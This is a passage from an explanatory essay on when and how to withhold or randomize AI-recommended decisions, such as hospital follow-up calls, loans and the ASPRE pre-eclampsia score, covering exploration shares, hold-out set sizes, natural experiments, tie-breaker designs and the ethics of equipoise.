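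Randomizing cost little, but it produced imprecise estimates. The roughly 59,000 random decisions were spread over 44 combinations of contact method and discount range, so only about 1,300 matched any one policy being tested. Borrowers also seldom repaid, with about 4% of loans recovered in a year. As a result, for a policy of visiting every borrower, the 90% intervals were about $180 wide, roughly three times as wide as intervals based on all the lender's records.

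The narrower intervals were misleading, however. When hidden facts about borrowers influenced whom the lender visited, estimates from the full records understated the value of visits by about a fifth. Their intervals contained the true value in only 2 of 20 runs in each version of the simulation. Intervals from the randomized decisions contained it in 17 of 20 runs in one version and 19 of 20 in the other.

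Even so, there were too few randomized decisions to choose reliably between policies. The best two policies differed by only $13 to $16 per decision in these runs. Using the randomized decisions, the lender would have picked the best of four policies in 6 of 20 runs in one version and 10 of 20 in the other. Using the full records, it would have picked the best policy in 8 and 10 runs, respectively.

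If the lender had randomized only between two policies, each would have received about 29,500 of the 59,000 random decisions, and the intervals would have been about a fifth as wide. But the lender could not then have used the randomized records to evaluate most other policies.

Such calculations leave out some harms. Li and colleagues recall that in 2000 Amazon randomly varied DVD prices to learn how price affected demand. Customers discovered that others were paying different prices for the same disc, accused the company of price discrimination, and still trusted it less after the experiment ended.

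## When withholding repays its cost, and how many cases to withhold

Evidence about the calls is worth gathering only if it might change what the hospital does. The hospital can estimate the test's value before it starts by weighing the useless calls it might stop against the harm the test might do.

### What a year of testing is worth

Suppose each call takes up nurses' time that could have prevented 0.02 readmissions elsewhere. If a call lowers the risk of readmission by 5 percentage points, as the AI predicts, it prevents a net 0.03 readmissions. If it does nothing, it adds a net 0.02. The hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI's prediction is right and a 20% chance that the calls do nothing. It will test for one year and act on the result for the next four, which cover 200,000 patients. It will keep the calls if the measured reduction exceeds 2.5 points and stop them otherwise.

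Without a test, the hospital would keep calling everyone, because the average call is worth 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.02 readmissions. Compared with that, the value of testing is

q × P(stop if useless) × G − (1 − q) × P(stop if useful) × B − C.

q is the 20% chance that the calls are useless. G is what the hospital saves by stopping useless calls for four years, which is 0.02 × 200,000 = 4,000 readmissions or the equivalent in nurses' time. B is what it loses by stopping useful calls for the same period, which is 0.03 × 200,000 = 6,000. C is the expected loss during the test. Withholding a call loses the hospital 0.03 if the calls work and saves it 0.02 if they don't, so the average loss per withheld call is 0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.02.

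With an exploration share of 1%, 500 patients miss a call, and the standard error of the measured effect is about 1.8 points. (For simplicity, this uses the same standard error whether or not the calls work.) The 2.5-point cutoff is then about 1.4 standard errors from both 0 and 5, so the result has an 8.2% chance of falling on the wrong side. The value of the test is

0.2 × 0.918 × 4,000 − 0.8 × 0.082 × 6,000 − 500 × 0.02 = 734 − 394 − 10 = 330.

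| Exploration share | Chance of a wrong decision | Saved by stopping useless calls | Lost by stopping useful calls | Lost during the test | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2% | 734 | 394 | 10 | 330 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 799 | 5 | 50 | 744 |
| 20% | Almost zero | 800 | 0 | 200 | 600 |

Knowing the answer for certain without running a test would be worth 800, so a 5% share captures most of the possible gain. The best share is between 4% and 5%. Compared with 5%, the hospital would gain only about 35 less with a share of 9%, but more than 400 less with a share of 1%. A share of 0.5% would be worse than no test, because the hospital would have a 16% chance of stopping calls that work.

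That last result is partly due to the 2.5-point rule, which doesn't take into account the hospital's 80% confidence in the calls. With a 1% share, the hospital would do better to stop the calls only if the measured reduction were below about 1.3 points, which would raise the net gain from 330 to about 510. With a 5% share, the evidence is strong enough that the exact cutoff hardly matters.

The calculation also allows for only two possibilities. If the calls really lowered readmissions by 2.2 points, the hospital would probably stop them, since 2.2 is below the cutoff. But that mistake would lose only 0.002 × 200,000 = 400 over four years, because calls that effective are barely worth their cost.

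### Why a good test can be too small to be significant

Mistakes are most likely when two options are nearly equal, which is also when they matter least. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, use this fact to work out how many customers a marketer should include in a test before giving everyone else the better version. Suppose individual responses have standard deviation s, and the marketer expects the two versions' true averages to vary with standard deviation σ around the same value. With N customers in all, the best number to try on each version is

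n* = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)².

For large N, the recommended test size grows roughly with the square root of N. Feit and Berman estimated s and σ from 2,101 past website tests. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the formula gives a test size of 2,284 people per version. A conventional calculation aimed at statistical significance calls for 18,468. The smaller test leads to choosing the worse page 10% of the time, but it produces 476 more clicks on average because fewer visitors see the worse page during the test.

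If the marketer already expects one option to be better, the two groups should differ in size. Feit and Berman looked at a retailer whose catalogs usually raised sales by more than they cost, although about 23% of mailings probably lost money. For a list of 100,000 customers, they recommended withholding the catalog from 588 people and sending it to 1,884 before deciding about the rest.

The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reviews work by Manski and Tetenov on trials designed to keep the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment below a set limit. According to the paper, such trials can be much smaller than conventional ones.

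These calculations depend on what the organization believes beforehand. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, ask what it can rule out without any such beliefs. In their setting, a test divides m people evenly between two options, and the other N − m people get whichever did better. If the options differ by τ and the test has probability e of picking the worse one, the total loss is

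(m/2)|τ| + (N − m)|τ|e.

Kawato and Sakaguchi prove that, under a normal approximation, testing more than a third of the population is never best. The limit comes from cases where the difference between the two options is tiny compared with the noise. If m of N people are tested, choosing by the result beats a coin flip by an amount proportional to √m, and the remaining N − m people benefit. The total gain is therefore proportional to (N − m)√m, which is largest at m = N/3. When the difference is easier to detect, the best test is smaller. There is no such limit with three or more options if their results may vary by different amounts.

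A hospital that also wants to use the records for other questions has a reason to withhold more calls than these tests require.

### How large a hold-out set should be

Retraining a model is one of those other uses. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues calculate how many patients to hold out for it. Their example is ASPRE, a score that uses measurements from early pregnancy to forecast the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers that risk but has slight risks too, so doctors reserve it for women who seem likely to need it. The score will become less accurate as the population changes, so it will need retraining.

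Retraining on women whose doctors used the score could be disastrous. In an exaggerated example, women with certain measurements have a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under ordinary care. The score flags them, nearly all of them take aspirin, and only 2% develop the condition. A new version trained on these records predicts a 2% risk for such women. Their doctors are reassured and monitor them less closely, and the risk rises to 70%. This is higher than the 60% without a score because doctors would then have treated some of these women anyway.

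Repeated retraining may not solve the problem. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, which leads to moderate treatment and a true risk of 30%. The score would then be accurate, but the patient would keep getting less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

A hold-out set avoids this by leaving some randomly chosen women without a score, so their records show the risk under ordinary care. Too small a set produces an inaccurate new score for everyone else, and too large a set deprives too many women of a useful one. With n women held out of N, the total cost is

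ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a woman without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a woman whose doctor uses a score trained on n cases. For ASPRE, the cost is simply the chance of pre-eclampsia.

Four assumptions guarantee a single best size:

- The care of women without a score doesn't depend on how many of them there are.
- More training data makes the score more useful.
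- A good enough score is better than none, and a poor enough one is worse.
- Each additional case improves the score by less than the one before.

To find the best size, measure both costs as the excess over what a perfect score would achieve. If the score's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and the excess cost is proportional to that error, then k₂(n) = c/n for some constant c. The total becomes

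ℓ(n) = k₁n + cN/n − c.

Its slope is k₁ − cN/n², which is zero when

n = √(cN/k₁).

The best size for the hold-out set therefore grows with the square root of the population. With four times as many pregnancies, the set should be twice as large, so the share of women held out falls by half. The set should grow because more women benefit from each improvement in the score. Reaching a fixed margin of error would take about the same number of withheld cases in a population of any size.

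Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, if risks change over time, the excess cost of never retraining, or of retraining on patients whose doctors used the score, grows at least in proportion to N. Hold-out sets with increasingly frequent updates can limit that growth to N^(2/3), assuming that risks change gradually and that the model can become arbitrarily accurate with enough data. If the model has errors that more data can't remove, costs grow in proportion to N even with a hold-out set, though they should still be lower than with the other two approaches.

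### About 10,000 pregnancies

For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, so N is 400,000. They assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem at highest risk of pre-eclampsia, and that aspirin cuts that risk by 37%. Without the score, existing guidelines would place only about 20% of the women who go on to develop pre-eclampsia in that top 10%.

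The best hold-out set is around 10,000 pregnancies. One method of estimation gives 12,684 and another 13,313, and the final recommendation is about 12,000, or 3% of the total. Women in the hold-out set have a 2.354% risk of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034% for the others. With 12,684 women held out, the total is

0.02354 × 12,684 + 0.02034 × 387,316 ≈ 8,177 cases.

Over five years, the hold-out set would have about 41 more cases than if those women had also had the new score. If nobody had a score, there would be about 9,400 cases in all. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it to estimate how quickly the score improves. A real hold-out plan would need the actual records.

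The exact size of the hold-out matters little, since the two estimates differ by 629 women but their expected totals differ by only 13 cases. As with the hospital's calls, withholding slightly too many is safer than withholding too few. The hold-out should also come late in each five-year period, so that the training data are recent when the new score is introduced.

The best size for a hold-out set need not produce the best possible score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' *Simulated example* (2025) simulates a population of 5,000 and often finds the lowest total cost at a size where the score is still substantially worse than it could be. Improving the score further would mean holding out more people than the improvement was worth. A more accurate type of model also doesn't necessarily need a smaller hold-out set.

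### Why untreated patients are not a hold-out set

Retraining the score on women who had a score but took no aspirin is not a substitute for using a hold-out set. One reason is that some women get aspirin in ordinary care without a score. A hold-out set measures the risk under that mixture of treatment, whereas the untreated group leaves out everyone who got aspirin.

Doctors also choose whom to treat, so the untreated women, like the patients the hospital's nurses skipped, are a poor comparison group. If doctors gave aspirin to every woman above a certain score, there would be no untreated high-risk women to learn from.

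Adding a record of who took aspirin to the model does not fix this. Unrecorded factors affect both the treatment and the outcome, and treatment decisions will change again when doctors start using the new score. Doctors may also respond to a high score in ways that nobody writes down, such as seeing the woman more often.

If some doctors never adopted the score, their patients can serve as a natural hold-out set, provided both the patients and their care are typical of the wider population. But doctors who refuse a new tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

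Members of the same research team faced the problem when they updated a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. They had no hold-out set, so they gave each patient the higher of the old score and a retrained one. This guards against falsely low scores, but it overstates some risks and could divert care from patients who need it more. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this method acceptable for a single update but not in the long run, because each repetition would push the scores further above the true risks.

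### Evidence from decisions already made

Sometimes existing practice already decides some cases almost at random. These natural experiments cause no additional harm, so they are worth looking for before withholding anything.

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are stricter than others. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a study that used these differences between judges to examine whether sentences affected the chance of another arrest within four years. The study covered 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003.

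The hospital could also estimate how calls affect readmissions if it assigned patients to nurses at random and some nurses called more patients than others. It would divide the difference in readmissions by the difference in calls, as it did when a draw hid the AI's advice, and the same limits apply. The nurses must also not differ in any other way that affects readmissions.

Random assignment can also test an AI's ranking of risks. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) discusses a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and researchers compare new arrests among the remaining 80 and the strict judge's 80. Both groups were released, so their outcomes are known, and the comparison shows whether the algorithm chose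 those 10 better than the strict judge would have.

Neither method reveals anything about defendants whom no judge would release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some of these defendants may not be eligible for bail. Studies of how judges respond to algorithms often also assume that each judge's tendency to follow the advice is fixed, an assumption that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticizes.

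If an AI recommends a call only when the forecast risk is at least 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% should be almost identical apart from the recommendation. Comparing them is called a regression discontinuity design. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) illustrates the design with a study of whether a CT scan using contrast dye damages the kidneys. Doctors usually ordered the scan when a blood test exceeded a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff averaged about 60 years old and those below it about 50, but the difference was much smaller close to the cutoff.

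The study found no sign of harm. It estimated the scan's effect on a standard measure of kidney function at −0.4, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 4.0. The interval was wide despite the study's 156,028 patients because few of them were near the cutoff and doctors did not always follow it. The method also fails if staff can alter a score so that it crosses the cutoff and the patient gets treated.

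Comparing cases just above and below a threshold tests the AI's forecasts only near that threshold. In the hospital's trial, the AI was right about low-risk patients, whose average forecast was 8%, but badly wrong about high-risk ones. Comparing only patients with forecasts near 10% could have made the AI look reliable.

Scoring patients repeatedly can also bias an evaluation. Some evaluations of hospital alerts compare patients whose highest score during their stay was just above the threshold with those whose highest score was just below it. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows that this comparison can mislead when an early alert changes a patient's later scores. For instance, treatment may keep a very sick patient's highest score just above the threshold when it would otherwise have risen much higher. The group just above the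 threshold then looks sicker than the group just below it. In one theoretical example, alerts that lower the risk by 4 points appear to raise it by 1. More data would not remove this bias, but using each patient's first score can, provided early and late alerts have the same effect.

Suppose the hospital staggers the rollout, giving the AI to ten wards in January and ten more in July. Comparing how readmissions change in the two groups during the first half of the year tests whether adopting the AI helps overall. It does not test the AI's claim about any particular call. The comparison is also misleading if the wards that start first were already improving faster. Drawing lots for the order would make the rollout a proper experiment with almost no added burden, since half the wards would have to wait anyway.

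*Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) summarizes Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already saw risk scores, but in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, only for defendants whose scores were below a cutoff. The start date and the cutoff make it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score itself.

When people override the AI's recommendation, their cases show what happens under the other decision, but a simple comparison with the remaining cases is confounded. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, develops methods to deal with this for bail decisions. It finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and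 fairness. Overrides can therefore show whose judgment to trust over the AI's, but they provide no evidence about the kinds of cases in which nobody ever overrides it.

### When to withhold nothing

If a natural experiment has already answered the question, randomizing may no longer be worthwhile. Suppose earlier evidence made the hospital 99% sure that the calls work as claimed. Removing the remaining doubt would prevent only 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 readmissions on average, while a 5% exploration share would cause about 74. The hospital's confidence has to come from evidence, because an AI's assurance that it is 99% sure is itself untested.

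A test is also worthless if no result would change a decision. If a law required the hospital to make the calls, or if the calls cost nothing, the hospital would save nothing by learning that they have no effect. The test could still be useful if its result might change other decisions, such as whether to trust the same AI about surgery.

There may be too few future cases to justify a test. A clinic that expects only 1,000 more patients could avoid at most 0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 4 readmissions by knowing the truth. Withholding 200 calls would cause as many on average and still leave a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. For the hospital's 5% test, the result has to guide about 12,600 later decisions, or three months of calls, to make up for the harm of withholding. If the hospital plans to replace the calls with home visits next month, it should not start the test.

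Whether to run a test also depends on its fixed cost. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) derives a best sample size equal to a square root minus a constant, where the square root rises with the stakes and falls with the cost of each observation. The best sample size is zero if this formula gives a negative number or if the evidence would be worth less than the fixed cost of collecting it. The hospital's 5% test gains the equivalent of avoiding 744 readmissions, so it is worth running unless setting it up costs more than making about 37,000 calls.

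Finally, withholding even one case may be unacceptable. In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' formula, k₁ is then infinite, so no hold-out set is small enough. The organization has to accept a less accurate score for everyone or rely on natural experiments. Conditions such as tooth decay are at the other extreme, because dentists usually manage well without a score and a missed case does little harm.

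## Which cases to randomize

So far, the hospital's draw has given every patient the same chance of missing a call. If the AI's estimates are right, the high-risk band would account for 55 of the 125 extra readmissions despite containing only a fifth of the patients, because a call lowers their risk by 11 percentage points. The hospital could withhold calls mostly from patients for whom a call seems to matter little. Unequal chances don't bias the results if the hospital records them and uses inverse propensity weighting, but they change which claims it can test.

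### When an equal chance is best

If an organization knows nothing about its options, or about the policies it will later want to evaluate, it is safest to give every option the same chance of being drawn. Douglas and colleagues prove this for inverse propensity weighting. Suppose a policy always takes one option, which succeeds with probability μ and was drawn with probability p. With n cases, the variance of the estimate is (μ/p − μ²)/n, which is large when p is small. Since the policy might take any of the options, equal probabilities keep the worst-case variance as low as possible.

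The best draw is different if the organization knows which policy it wants to evaluate and how often each option succeeds. If the policy takes option a with probability π(a), the draw should take it with a probability proportional to

π(a) × √μ(a).

Suppose option A succeeds 90% of the time and option B 10%, and the policy chooses A in 10% of cases and B in 90%. The formula gives A 25% of the draws. A gets more than 10% because failures add nothing to the weighted total, so an option that often succeeds causes more of the random error. With this draw, 30% of cases succeed, compared with 18% if the organization ran the policy, and the estimate has about a quarter less variance. Douglas and colleagues prove that the best draw never has a lower success rate or a higher variance than running the policy. If the policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, the best way to evaluate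 it is to run it.

The gain can be large when there are many options. In the simulation of a service with 10,000 items, 1,000 well-chosen observations matched 100,000 uniform ones. The best item succeeded about 10% of the time, and each item's success rate was 1% lower than that of the item ranked just above it. Of 1,000 items drawn uniformly, only about one would be among the policy's ten. The policy's estimated success rate would then be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that one recommendation succeeded, although the true rate was about 9%.

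A hospital that only chooses between calling and not calling has no such waste to remove. Targeting also depends on forecasts of which options will succeed, and these may leave out an option the policy would choose. Very noisy forecasts can make a targeted draw worse than a uniform one, so Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling forecasts toward their average before using them to set probabilities. A hospital should be especially careful because the forecasts it would use are the ones it wants to test.

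### Exploring without doing much worse than usual

Companies often limit their losses from exploration by following their usual policy most of the time and choosing uniformly at random in the remaining cases. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) look for the choice probabilities that make the least likely option as likely as possible while still earning at least a fraction α of what the usual policy would earn. They show that mixing in uniform random choices is usually not the best way to do this.

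In their example, the usual policy takes three options with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and α is 0.8. If nobody knows how good the options are, any one of them could be the only one with value. Each option must therefore keep at least 80% of its usual probability, or 8%, 24% and 48%. The remaining 20% is free for exploration.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
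| Usual policy 80% of the time, uniform draw otherwise | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| As much uniform exploration as the constraint allows | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Zhu and Kveton's method | 26% | 26% | 48% |

The method is called water-filling because it adds the free probability to the lowest option until that option matches the next, then raises both together. Uniform exploration wastes some of the free probability on options that already have plenty of data. Water-filling gives option A about 27% more cases than the best uniform mixture under the same constraint.

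A hospital can explore more if it already knows something about the outcomes. Suppose the hospital, which normally calls everyone, sets α at 0.95 and counts each patient who stays out of hospital as a success. If it knows nothing else, it can withhold at most 5% of calls. If it is sure that between 80% and 90% of patients stay out of hospital when called, and at least 75% when not called, it can withhold up to 30%.

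Such a constraint can be very lenient in medicine. In the worst case, 15,000 patients would miss a call and 2,250 more of them would be readmitted, yet the hospital would still achieve 95% of its usual success rate. Zhu and Kveton designed the method for online platforms, where a small drop in average results may be all that matters. A hospital would do better to limit extra readmissions directly, with a separate limit for each type of patient so that good results for some can't hide harm to others.

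### Randomizing the close calls

Another approach is to randomize only the cases where the decision is close. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. It has four steps:

1. Score every case by how strongly it seems to call for the treatment.
2. Treat every case above an upper cutoff.
3. Refuse every case below a lower cutoff.
4. Draw lots for the cases in between, and compare those who got the treatment with those who did not.

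If the two cutoffs are equal, nobody is randomized and the result is a regression discontinuity design. If the band between them covers everyone, the result is an ordinary randomized trial.

Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculate how wide the band should be. In their main model, scores are spread evenly, half of all cases get the treatment, and lots with even odds decide the middle fraction Δ. Average results follow one straight line for treated cases and another for untreated ones. Compared with a design that randomizes nobody, the precision of the estimated effect (one divided by its variance) is then higher by a factor of

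1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²).

If the benefit rises with the score, randomizing also reduces the total benefit, because some people with higher scores go without the treatment while some with lower scores get it. This loss is proportional to Δ². It is small for a narrow band because the band contains few people and they would benefit by similar amounts.

| Share of cases randomized | Precision, compared with a full trial | Cost, compared with a full trial |
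|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| One third | 41% | 11% |
| Half | 58% | 25% |
| Two thirds | 77% | 44% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The best width is

Δ* = √(1 − β₃/λ),

where β₃ measures how quickly the benefit rises with the score and λ is the value of extra precision for future decisions. If β₃ is at least as large as λ, the organization should randomize nobody. Owen and Varian admit that λ is hard to choose, and suggest using the narrowest band that gives a required share of a full trial's precision. For 75%, that means randomizing about 65% of cases.

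The precision in the table depends heavily on the straight lines, which let results near the middle stand in for results at the extremes. When Owen and Varian fit curved (quadratic) relationships instead, the most precise estimate of the effect at any score without randomization is worse than the least precise one from a full trial. A tie-breaker design falls in between. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) points out that planners must choose the design before they know which model they will fit to the data, which is a reason to trust the comparison inside the band more than any conclusion about cases outside it.

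### Unemployment claimants in Kentucky

Kentucky used a tie-breaker design in the 1990s to decide which unemployed people had to take part in job-search help or training to keep their benefits (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002, *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*). A statistical model gave each claimant a score from 1 to 20, with higher scores for people likely to stay on benefits longer. Each local office filled its places from the highest score down. If an office had seven places left and ten claimants with a score of 11, a random draw decided which seven had to take part.

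The draw did not reduce the number of people served, because the offices could not serve everyone anyway. But it produced little data. Of 57,779 claimants between October 1994 and June 1996, only 1,981 were in a group that needed a draw, partly because a strong economy left many offices with room for all their claimants. Black and colleagues compared people within each of the 286 groups because the chance of selection differed between groups.

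Claimants who had to attend received $143 less in benefits on average and earned $1,054 more over the following year. They also spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits, although errors in the records may exaggerate that figure. Many stopped claiming when they got the letter about the requirement, before they had received any help. The program cost about $12 per person, so it was worthwhile for the people in the draw.

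The scores were less useful for choosing whom to include. Black and colleagues found little evidence that people with higher scores benefited more, although the offices had given them priority. They could test this because the cutoff varied with each office's capacity, so the draws covered scores from 6 to 19. A hospital could do something similar by varying the cutoff between wards and weeks. However, most of the variation in Kentucky was between offices, so differences between scores partly reflected differences between offices. The draws also gave no direct evidence about claimants with a score of 20, the group predicted to need help most.

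### Loans for applicants a lender had rejected

Exploration can also mean giving people something they would normally be refused. This addresses the problem of the small-loans company that had no repayment data on the applicants its officers turned down. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) persuaded a South African lender to reconsider some first-time applicants it had rejected. The usual loan ran for four months at an annual interest rate of 200%.

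In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved about 1,700 applications as usual. They divided the rest into 787 marginal applications and 705 clear rejections, which had problems such as suspected fraud or very bad credit histories. The officers then received computer-generated instructions to approve a random selection of the marginal applications. The chance of selection was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse scores. The clear rejections had no chance of approval.

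The officers made only 53% of the loans the computer approved, because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risky borrowers. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared the applicants the computer approved with those it rejected, whether or not the officers followed its decision.

Six to twelve months later, applicants assigned to approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more stress and depression. The extra loans seem to have made money for the lender, though much less than its ordinary loans did. The lender's senior managers had suspected that their branches were too strict, and the experiment suggests they were right about these applicants. It does not show whether any of the 705 clearly rejected applicants would also have repaid.

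Results from one band of borrowers may not apply to another. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) used a similar design with marginal applicants who ran small businesses in Manila. It did not find general support for the usual argument that credit increases profits, business size and household spending.

### Withholding calls only where the claimed benefit is small

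Suppose the hospital withholds calls only from patients for whom the AI predicts a benefit of less than 2 percentage points. There are 10,000 such patients, all in the low-risk band, and their average predicted readmission rate is 5% without a call and 4% with one. Withholding a quarter of their calls leaves 2,500 patients uncalled, the same number as withholding an equal 5% of calls across all patients. If the AI's predictions are right, this reduces the extra readmissions from 125 to 25. The earlier calculation valued the nurses' time at 2 points per call, so these calls would not be worth making even by the AI's own predictions.

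If the hospital randomizes only patients with small claimed benefits, it learns nothing about anyone else. With that limit, it would probably have missed that calls help high-risk patients by about 2 points instead of the claimed 11, and it would have kept giving those patients priority for no good reason.

The reduction in harm is also smaller than it appears, because the 125 comes from the claims that the hospital wants to test. Based on the measured effects, an equal share causes 55 extra readmissions. The narrow draw still causes about 25, if the AI is right about those patients.

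| Who may miss a call | Patients not called | Extra readmissions if the AI is right | Extra readmissions using the measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all patients | 2,500 | 125 | 55 |
| 25% of those with a claimed benefit under 2 points | 2,500 | 25 | 25 |
| The same, plus 2% of the high-risk band | 2,700 | 47 | 29 |

The last row adds a few of the patients with the largest claimed benefits. Leaving 200 of them uncalled gives a margin of error of about 7 points on their benefit, which would usually be enough to tell a benefit of 11 points from one of 2. Large claimed benefits are risky to test, but it takes fewer patients to show that they are badly wrong. For the 10,000 patients with small claimed benefits, withholding 2,500 calls gives a margin of about 1 point, which is as large as the average benefit claimed.

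Owen and Varian suggest a similar change to the tie-breaker design, in which an organization treats the clearest cases with probability 1 − ε instead of always, and the weakest with probability ε instead of never. If ε is small, this hardly changes the balance between what the organization loses by randomizing and how precise its estimates are. It also gives every case some chance of either decision, so the organization can estimate effects outside the band, though not very precisely, without assuming straight lines.

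### Pre-approved options and decisions that can't be undone

Some options should have no chance of being drawn, however much the organization would learn from trying them. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents that choose between software tools, for example to read a document or close a support ticket. A separate program first removes every action the agent has no permission to take. The random draw then includes only the remaining actions and the option of doing nothing. The program checks permission again just before the action runs.

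Li rules out forbidden actions entirely instead of subtracting a penalty from their scores, because a high enough predicted reward could outweigh any penalty. Doctors at a hospital could likewise list which options, such as a call, a text message or a home visit, are acceptable for each type of patient, and let the computer draw only from that list. Patients with only one acceptable option would not be randomized.

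Permitting an agent to take an action does not guarantee that the action will be tested or that it is safe. If the agent never tries the action, Li's system reports the value of any policy that relies on it as unknown. An agent may also be wrong to close a ticket even when it has permission to do so.

Some policies can still be compared even if they include untested actions. Li shows that if two policies make the same untested choice, its unknown result cancels out when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's. The hospital can therefore use its narrow draw to learn whether to stop calling patients with small claimed benefits. It would call everyone else under either policy, so the unknown benefit of those calls doesn't affect the difference.

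The list of acceptable options should also depend on whether a mistake can be undone. In Li's experiments, every action runs on a fresh copy of a small database, so a bad one does no lasting damage. Few decisions about people can be reset this way, but some are partly reversible. The South African lender risked a limited amount on each applicant, with a median loan of $127. The hospital could randomly delay calls by three days instead of withholding them, which would probably do less harm. But that would test only the value of calling early, and a patient could still fall seriously ill during the delay.

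For an irreversible decision, like performing surgery or deleting the only copy of a file, an organization can randomize an earlier step, such as whether a second doctor reviews the case. This tests whether the review helps, but not what the operation achieves. If no acceptable experiment can measure the operation's effect, the organization should leave it untested and not treat the AI's forecast as established.

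## Whether advice believed to be better may be withheld

A doctor who thinks a call would help a patient normally has a duty to arrange it. A random draw that cancels the call seems to break that duty, even if the likely harm is small and the evidence will help thousands of later patients. Clinical trials have raised the same problem for decades. The usual answer is that a random draw is acceptable only when there is real uncertainty about which option is better, but people who accept this still disagree about whose uncertainty counts.

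### One doctor's doubt or the profession's

*Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) summarizes the legal scholar Charles Fried's view that a doctor may offer a patient a place in a randomized trial only if that doctor is unsure which treatment is better. Fried called this uncertainty equipoise in 1974.

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) argues that a strict version of this rule would make most trials nearly impossible. Researchers rarely start a trial without some reason to think the new treatment is better. Even if the evidence is perfectly balanced at the start, the first pair of results upsets that balance, because it adds as much evidence as any later pair. Freedman describes a breast cancer trial that closed because it could not enroll enough patients. Its investigators attributed much of the difficulty to doctors who already preferred one of the treatments.

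Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, requires uncertainty within the profession rather than in the individual doctor. It exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will. A doctor who favors one treatment may still enter patients in the trial, as long as competent colleagues favor the other. Freedman argues that medical standards come from evidence that convinces the profession, so even a doctor's strong hunch has no special authority.

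By this standard, the AI's confidence in its own advice is no reason to forbid randomization. If the AI estimates that a call lowers the risk of readmission by 5 percentage points, but nobody has evidence that would convince a skeptical clinician, the estimate carries no more weight than a doctor's hunch.

Freedman also requires that the trial be able to settle the disagreement, which affects the hospital's choice of exploration share. Withholding 1% of calls harms fewer patients than withholding 5%, but the result might be too imprecise to settle the disagreement. The smaller test could then be less ethical, because patients would have gone without calls and nobody would have learned enough to change their mind.

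Some ethicists combine the two standards, using Freedman's to decide whether a trial may start and Fried's to decide whether a particular patient may join. *In the Literature* (2004), a commentary in a medical ethics journal, objects that when the profession is divided, an individual doctor's judgment rests on the same grounds that made Fried's test unreliable. This is a good objection to relying on a doctor's general preference for one treatment, but it is weaker when the doctor knows something specific about the patient. If a patient lives alone and seemed confused at discharge, nearly all clinicians might agree that the patient should be called, even if they disagree about calls in general.

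### The hold-out dilemma

Equipoise is harder to find once an AI is in use. Chislett and colleagues describe a dilemma for hold-out sets: if decisions made with the AI's scores are known to be better, there is no equipoise and the hold-out patients get worse care, but if the decisions are no better, there is no reason to use the AI.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that nobody yet knows whether the advice is better. Chislett and colleagues accept that equipoise may exist when a hospital first introduces an AI, until someone establishes that it works. A random draw is therefore easiest to justify at launch. But a hospital that calls every patient never learns whether the calls work, so equipoise can last much longer there, however much its staff come to trust the AI.

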